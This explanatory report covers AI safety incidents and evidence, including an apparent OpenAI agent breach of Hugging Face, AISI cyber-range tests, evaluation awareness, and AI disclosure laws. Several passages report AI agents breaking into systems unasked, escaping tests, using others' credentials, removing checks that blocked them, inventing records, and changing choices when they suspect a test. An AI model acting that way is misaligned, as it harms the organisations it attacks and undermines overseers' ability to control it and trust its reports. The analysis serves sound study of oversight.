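Each of these corrections made the incidents look worse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, and they show why a company's first account shouldn't settle a question of safety. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny exposed a failure before the investigators had begun. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

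The two companies were open in different ways. OpenAI published a long technical account and had outside investigators on site within about a week of its first statement, but on narrow terms. Anthropic searched more widely, released the full transcript of one attack, and explicitly withdrew claims it had made. It also agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks, which could cover transcripts from outside the incident period and confidential information from staff. Neither company told the public about its early incidents when they happened. OpenAI had seen warning signs and misjudged them, while Anthropic says it didn't know its tests were connected to the internet.

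### A near miss or a loss of control

The reassuring interpretation is that the system worked. Hugging Face cut the agents off, the harm was modest, and OpenAI admitted what had happened, delayed research to make repairs and let outsiders examine the evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The disclosure also led Anthropic to stop its tests, which helped prevent further accidents, at least for a while.

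On the other reading, OpenAI lost control of its models and found out late. By then, Hugging Face had already contained the attack on its systems. Meanwhile, agents remained active inside OpenAI's network and, on 19 July, gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different model, in a separate test that day, did something similar using material left behind by earlier agents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

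OpenAI's own chronology supports the second reading on control. The company had three chances to investigate properly before the attack, and it didn't understand what its models had done until nine days after they entered Hugging Face. The reassuring reading is stronger on harm and on honesty after 20 July. It remains uncertain whether the harm stayed small for reasons that would hold in a future incident.

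An outside search of all OpenAI's test and training records, on the scale of Anthropic's, would show whether the incident was a rare event. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe, but METR was not allowed to investigate whether there was a pattern. METR has counted 44 incidents across major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

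Researchers could also rerun the model in a sealed copy of the test, with a hospital or a power company in place of Hugging Face, to see whether it would hold back. Anthropic's reruns show how much this method can change the understanding of an incident. Locking the research model away was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented METR from doing such a rerun. Finally, an investigator with legal powers could question the people who let testing continue on 27 June and 7 July. Better alerts would not be enough if those people had understood the danger and felt pressure to carry on.

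### Whether the disclosure changed public trust

The available polls show no clear effect of the incident on public trust in AI. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 US adult citizens on 25–27 July, a few days after OpenAI's statement, and found that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, while 11% did. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* reports that about three-quarters expressed similar distrust in a poll around the start of June, though the wording may have differed. Many people may not have heard the news by late July, and most of those who had heard it probably already distrusted AI.

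The question also fits the event poorly, because someone who thinks AI should not make ethical decisions could still conclude from the incident either that OpenAI is careless or that it is unusually frank. Campaigners have used the story anyway. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which a message that included the Hugging Face attack won support for safety rules among both conservatives and liberals. The focus groups tested how persuasive the message was, and support for rules can rise without any change in trust.

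Pollsters could separate the failure's effect on trust from the effect of admitting it by describing the same break-in to three groups. They would tell the first group that the company reported it, the second that the victim exposed it, and the third nothing about how it came to light. Schilke and Reimann's experiments on AI use at work suggest that exposure would reduce trust in the company most. If admission reduced trust nearly as much, companies with undiscovered incidents would have little reason to disclose them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, unless the law required it.

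## What testing can show about rare failures

Until July 2026, as far as the public knew, no OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems. That record was weak evidence that none would. Even dangerous systems seldom cause disasters, so a short history will probably contain none whether or not the systems are safe.

If a disaster were equally likely every year, regardless of what happened in other years, five years without one would still be compatible with an annual chance of 45%, at the 95% confidence level common in statistics. Twenty years without one would be compatible with an annual chance of almost 14%. The same method shows how much a tester learns when a system passes every test.

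### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

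*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that passes 10,000 tests could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 uses, or 300,000 times in a billion uses. To lower that limit to one failure in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion tests without a failure.

The limit isn't an estimate, and the system may never fail at all. But some quite dangerous systems would usually get through 10,000 tests:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
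|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 |

The tests would almost certainly catch the first system, but they hardly distinguish the last two, although one fails ten times as often as the other. A clean record multiplies the odds that a system is the safer of the two by only about 1.1, the same factor as the careless auditor's label in the earlier example. This limitation doesn't matter if each failure is a badly worded email, but it is serious if the failure is drastic.

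### What driverless miles have established

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no worse. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover even the shorter distance.

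Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before driverless cars go on general release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many are on the road, where other road users become part of the test. Releasing imperfect cars early might save lives by helping them improve faster, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

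Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about that far. Its most detailed figures cover 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026. In the table, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
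| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

In September 2026 Waymo extended the record to more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

This is strong evidence about injuries. The March figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50, and chance can't plausibly explain such a gap. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, but it doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, where the gap is even larger.

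The comparison applies to the places where the cars have driven. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars depend on roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo publishes no separate figure because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, 270 million miles would bring about 2.9 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash over that distance, the upper limit on their rate would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09. The fleet covered about 50 million miles between March and June, so it has probably since passed 275 million, the distance at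 which the upper limit would match the national rate if there were still no fatal crashes. But that would show only that the cars were no worse than a national average that includes rural roads and motorways, and Waymo itself considers that average the wrong comparison.

Cars that so rarely injure anyone seriously probably don't kill more people than human drivers do. But this is inferred from nonfatal crashes, and it could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal.

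### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, which gives it more data but weakens conclusions about the current version. The computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. An update could introduce a fault that the earlier miles would not have revealed.

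Littlewood and Strigini had made the general case in 1993. Some software has to be far more reliable than a car. For the most critical systems on an airliner, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

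They also worked out how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given only how long it has already done so. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). On that evidence alone, a system that has been tested for a year without failing has only about an even chance of getting through the next year, and about a one in eleven chance of getting through the next ten years.

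Besides test results, engineers can point to good design, experience with similar products and backup systems as evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence raised the reliability engineers could demonstrate, but not to the levels the most critical software required. Mathematical proof can give stronger evidence for some properties.

People reasonably trust bridges that nobody has loaded to breaking point, because engineers understand how steel behaves. Developers don't understand the inner workings of a large AI model nearly as well, so they depend more on tests, even though tests are least able to help with rare failures.

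### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The 3/*n* rule also requires trials that are independent and typical of real use, and tests of frontier models are usually neither. A tester might write 100 slightly different versions of each of 100 scenarios, for 10,000 prompts in total. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, these count as only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.03%. Real users also include people who try to make the model fail and can keep rewording a request until it works.

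OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might face, so developers rely on proxies. One of OpenAI's methods uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. A deliberate search finds rare faults much faster than random sampling, but because the searcher chooses the cases, the results don't show how often the faults would occur in ordinary use.

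A dangerous-capability test instead measures whether a model *can* do something harmful when someone tells it to and gives it tools and time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to break into. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have about a one in three chance of seeing only failures. A month later, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

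AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two did. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

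Twelve runs can establish a capability much more firmly than they can rule one out:

| Result of 12 runs | What it establishes at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 successes | The model succeeds at least 78% of the time in this test |
| 12 failures | The model succeeds no more than 22% of the time in this test |

A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts would fail all 12 runs more often than not, but an attacker could keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, 20 attempts would cost $3,360, a small sum for access to a company's network.

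A model may also fail a test because of how the test was designed rather than a lack of ability. AISI has measured greater capability in agents when they can use more computing power, so a tight limit can make a model look safer than it is. Failing a hard test doesn't show that a model is unable to do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but copies of it had taken part in the real attack on Hugging Face in July.

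Successful attacks in tests can also be hard to interpret. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, and a setup error let the models reach internal services directly. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

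These limits mostly make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. But better tools or human guidance could make the models more effective. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the results show. The result is therefore good evidence that the models have a dangerous ability, but it can't reliably be used to estimate how many real companies they could breach.

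Developers can respond to this uncertainty by acting before they have proof. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets with little human direction. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level, and that it had stepped up testing of its safeguards. Taking precautions when danger can't be ruled out puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. It also gives a company a commercial reason to look less hard for dangerous capabilities, unless someone else can run the tests too.

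### When a model suspects a test

The tests discussed so far rely on the assumption that a model would behave the same way outside the test, which is getting harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

This leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when the thought doesn't arise, although it may behave the same way. At that rate, 1,000 test cases would include only 40 in which the model didn't raise the possibility. If it behaved well in all 1,000, the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour would appear to be 0.3%. For situations in which it suspects nothing, the limit would be about 7%, because it would be based on only those 40 cases.

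An OpenAI study published in November 2026 found that six models heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real programming work, according to Infobae. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of cases in the test, compared with 5% to 24% in real use. These results run counter to the worry that models behave better when they think someone is checking.

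The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. When they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warnings for a trick. The researchers tested only six models and could only roughly match the test cases to real ones.

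Even so, OpenAI points out that the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to check whether a new model is worse than the last one, but not to tell the public how often the model will misbehave.

Knowing that a model suspects it is being tested is of limited use without knowing how this changes its behavior. Anthropic's own audits found that in 43% of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The criticism is fair, since readers can't correct a score without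 knowing whether it is too high or too low.

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the science by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2026 edition treats this as part of a wider problem, and warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It adds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Requiring tests by law would not remove this problem.

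### Regulating what nobody can measure

If tests can't show whether a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance, governments have to decide what to do without knowing which. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that they should prepare anyway. He takes the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for events that are hard to predict, have extreme effects and seem easy to explain afterwards.

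Kolt thinks companies will do too little about such events by themselves, because they compete to release the most capable models and wouldn't bear most of the losses from a disaster that harmed society at large. Governments tend to neglect the same risks, because conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that look improbable or are hard to quantify. He found that the American and European proposals of the time dealt mainly with immediate harms.

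He proposes five principles for regulators. They should make anticipating large-scale harm an explicit goal. They should use several strategies whose failures are unrelated, choose strategies that can grow with the technology, and keep trying new ones. They should also give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent. But if both rely on the same test, and the model recognises it, they may still miss one in ten.

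The last principle is more contentious. Suppose a safety rule costs €20 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost €100 billion. If the annual chance is one in 1,000, the rule prevents an average of €50 million in damage a year and is worth having. If the chance is one in 10,000, it prevents only €5 million, less than it costs. No feasible test could distinguish between these two chances, and Kolt's extra weight on the worst case would favour the rule either way. Taken too far, the same reasoning would justify almost any expense against any imaginable disaster, so a government that accepts it still needs some evidence that the danger is possible and that the rule would reduce it.

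Critics object that speculative risks draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Officials have limited time, and a law written around catastrophes can leave out everyday injustice. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, doesn't cover large numbers of wrongful decisions. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal harmed hundreds of thousands of people, and both involved fairly simple technology.

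Kolt replies that policymakers have a duty to deal with both. He adds that large-scale dangers were receiving far less money and effort, and that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. These claims describe the field before the most recent models and laws, so they are weak evidence of neglect today. A better reply is that some of the dangers are no longer speculative. AI agents have broken into real companies without anyone asking them to, and government testers have measured how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. This reply covers only the dangers for which such evidence exists.

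Some safeguards serve both purposes. Investigators who can demand a company's records could use that power after a wrongful debt scheme or after a model's escape from a test environment. But a specialist who spends a month checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon can't spend that month checking a benefits system for discrimination. Work on the benefits system is easier to evaluate, because an auditor can count wrongful decisions before and after a correction and find out within a year or two whether it worked.

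## What companies and public bodies disclose in practice

Outsiders can't judge what a company's safety tests prove unless the company publishes them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 AI companies and found that 12 had published tests of what their main model could do. Only four had tested the model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Companies have less incentive to publish risk results, since bad ones could help someone sue them, while good capability results help to sell the model.

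### How the index scores companies

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It ranks companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. The researchers give each company one point for each of 100 specific items it discloses about its main model. In 2025, 34 of these items concerned what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concerned the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concerned its use after release.

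For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers prepared reports on six others from public documents and used an AI agent to help find material they had missed. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could correct them or disclose more. These replies raised the average score by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

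| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies' own reports, and researchers' reports on six others |

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. That edition, published in December 2025, still seems to be the latest. A high score doesn't show that a model is safe, because companies earn points for disclosing information, whether it is favorable or unfavorable. A company can sometimes earn a point just by naming another company that holds the information.

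Companies are most secretive about their training data. On average, they earned 15% of the points for describing its properties, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for data on how people use the model, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact, including who uses it and in which products. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the questions in its published tests, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or had been trained on them. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three published evidence of how well these worked. No company gave detailed usage figures for its main model, which researchers would need to turn a count of incidents into a failure rate.

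### Why the average fell in 2025

The index had changed, so the fall of 17 points does not necessarily mean that companies had become much more secretive. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were the same. Several indicators had become stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

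The companies had changed as well. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the nine that returned from 2024 averaged 49. The way researchers gathered information also mattered, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as much as the others. Comparing the same companies removes most of the fall:

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
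|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Nine companies scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| Seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 | −2 |

The questions behind the last row were different and some were harder, so it doesn't prove that openness held steady. The average also hides large changes in individual scores, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and IBM rising from 64 to 95. The number of companies that wrote a report fell from 14 to seven, and declining to write one can be a retreat from openness. Mistral, which stopped writing one, fell from 55 to 18.

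Facts that companies once disclosed and then withheld are better evidence of declining transparency. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy use and carbon emissions of training, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Some companies have become more secretive, but the headline average exaggerates the change across the industry.

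Much of the 21-point rise in 2024 also came from a change in method. The researchers had started asking companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is some evidence that a ranking can make companies publish more. Law may have the same effect. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise later scores.

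### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers who use software to score or screen job applicants. They must have an independent auditor examine the software every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It relies on publicity and the threat of action under other laws to make employers choose fairer tools.

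For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the documents in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. Others may use it in ways the law doesn't cover, since the law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a conclusion that people reached by other means. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets any of these conditions and doesn't have to tell anyone. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance",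 meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, and perhaps most, fall short of that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. These clients may have decided that publishing a bad result was riskier than hiding it, since the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

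Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. The researchers also showed that counting applicants who don't state their sex or race could change many of the results. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.84 times the men's. If it also selects 8 of another 40 women who didn't state their sex, the true ratio is 0.71.

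In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department responsible. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Neither count covers employers that published nothing.

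The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources. Relying on complaints works poorly for this law, because an applicant who finds no audit usually can't tell whether the law was broken.

### Britain's register of government algorithms

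Governments also disclose their own use of AI. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, is a form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The completed forms make up a public register. Central departments must now fill one in for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025).

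The register grew slowly until the government set a deadline. It had only 33 records in January 2025, according to parliamentary committee figures in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. By May it had more than 70. The government then promised to publish records for departments' known tools by the end of the year, and it met that target. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, gives a total of 125 records in 2026.

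The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and left out the public bodies attached to them, so it was easier to meet than it sounds. Each organisation names an official responsible for the accuracy of its records, but nobody outside the organisation verifies them. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), an organisation faces no formal consequences for leaving a tool out. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture" of central government's use of data and algorithms. A journalist could test that description by listing the AI systems that departments have bought and checking whether each one has a record.

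The Government Digital Service also says that in March 2026 it assessed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. It did this by analysing the records themselves, so the assessment could show whether they are clear but not whether anyone has read them.

Other governments that rely on self-reporting have similar problems. New York City depends on its agencies to declare their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI, but ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative.

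Even an incomplete register can help people who already suspect a problem. An advice charity that notices benefit claims being wrongly refused could look up which tool the office uses and what it is supposed to do. The charity would still need the tool's error rate, or a sample of decisions, to show that the tool was at fault.

### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure at the moment someone meets an AI system or its output. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and has three main duties:

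- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI.
- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a way that software can detect.
- Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, must tell the people who see them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, covers the second and third duties. It is voluntary, but the Commission and a board of national representatives have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026). The Commission issued its final guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began (Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, 2026). AI systems already on the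 market had until 2 December to comply.

It is therefore too early for a compliance record like New York's. Outsiders should be able to check compliance with the marking duty fairly easily, by generating 100 images with a company's tool and counting how many carry a detectable mark. Unlabelled deepfakes are harder to check because someone must first establish that AI made them.

The Act also leaves publishers some of the discretion that New York leaves employers. A text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, and readers can't see how careful the review was. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, much more than in New York. Even if every publisher complied, people might not judge content better, since labels in the earlier experiments also made some unlabelled falsehoods more believable.

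### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Researchers have had longer to study disclosure rules in other fields. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain the fall in admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

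The result about illness became a standard argument for disclosure, but it hasn't held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, although they hadn't changed how they graded restaurants. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors may be tempted to add a point to a score of 89 to spare a restaurant a B.

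Surgeons' report cards had a more harmful effect. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in those states with elderly patients elsewhere. Because hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack, the study could use all heart-attack patients to check whether surgeons were selecting healthier people to operate on.

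Dranove and colleagues found that after the report cards came out, surgeons shifted operations towards healthier patients. Very ill patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them, which was a benefit, but overall their health outcomes got worse and costs rose. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A made-up hospital shows how its published figure can improve while more patients die. Of its 100 heart patients, 80 are fairly healthy and have a 1% chance of dying after surgery. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% chance of dying if surgeons operate and a 20% chance if they don't. For simplicity, the figures are unadjusted:

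| Policy | Published death rate after surgery | Expected deaths among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| Refuse the 20 very ill patients | 1.0% | 4.8 |

Even when surgeons' figures are adjusted for how ill their patients are, surgeons can improve them by avoiding patients who are sicker than they look on paper. Perfect adjustment would remove this incentive, but surgeons can see signs of risk that aren't in the statistics. Similarly, a benefits office could publish its chatbot's error rate and then lower it by having the chatbot decline the hardest questions.

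### When disclosure changes conduct

Restaurant grades and report cards gave people a simple fact with which to compare their options. The AI disclosures are mostly harder to compare or to act on:

| Disclosure | What people see | Who can act on it | An easy way to game or avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | A letter at the door | Diners, by eating elsewhere | Lenient inspection |
| Surgeons' report card | An adjusted death rate | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Refusing the sickest patients |
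| New York hiring audit | Tables somewhere on an employer's website | Applicants, mainly by not applying | Deciding that the law doesn't apply |
| British register | A detailed description of one tool | Journalists, campaigners and members of parliament | Leaving a tool out |
| Article 50 label | A notice that AI is involved | Readers and online platforms | Publishing without a label |
| Transparency index | A score out of 100 | Business customers and policymakers | Disclosing what is harmless |

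A disclosed fact has to be comparable as well as simple. The label "This text was made with AI" is simple, but it doesn't help anyone tell a careful publisher from a careless one. The impact ratios in New York's audits are comparable in principle, but no public body collects them in one place, and a ratio based on incomplete data may be misleading.

Readers also need a realistic alternative. A diner can easily go to another restaurant, but an applicant who distrusts an employer's software may have to give up on the job. New York's law doesn't require employers to offer a human assessment instead, although other laws sometimes do, for example for disabled applicants.

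The index offers some indirect evidence that customers who can act make companies more open. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on part of the model's risk, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. But with so few companies, IBM's unusual openness accounts for part of the difference.

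Gaming is the hardest problem to solve, because pressure to improve a figure also encourages people to manipulate it. An inspector who arrives unannounced and decides what to measure makes gaming harder. Under New York City's law on hiring software, the employer decides whether the law applies, chooses and pays the auditor, and posts the result. The city could remove much of this freedom by requiring every large employer to file a short declaration saying whether it uses hiring software and, if it believes the law doesn't cover that software, why. An employer could still lie, but inspectors would have a specific statement to check.

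Disclosure to the public is least likely to change conduct when the main danger is a rare catastrophe. No safety figure for such events is as easy to understand as a restaurant's letter grade. Published results of a risk test can still be useful if specialists read them and a regulator, an investor or the company's own staff can act on what the specialists find.

### What openness costs

Companies and governments give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information behind 27 of the index's 100 indicators was proprietary. According to Wan and colleagues, Google argued that figures on computing power could reveal its methods to competitors, and that details of training data could help someone tamper with that data.

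The argument about trade secrets is plausible, but its strength is hard to measure. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. Both also published how much computing power they used, so some companies can evidently tolerate this openness. However, they sell to businesses that value it, and the models thought to have needed the most computing power come from the companies that disclose least about it. A rival might learn much more from the same figures about a leading model, though a regulator could still ask for them in confidence.

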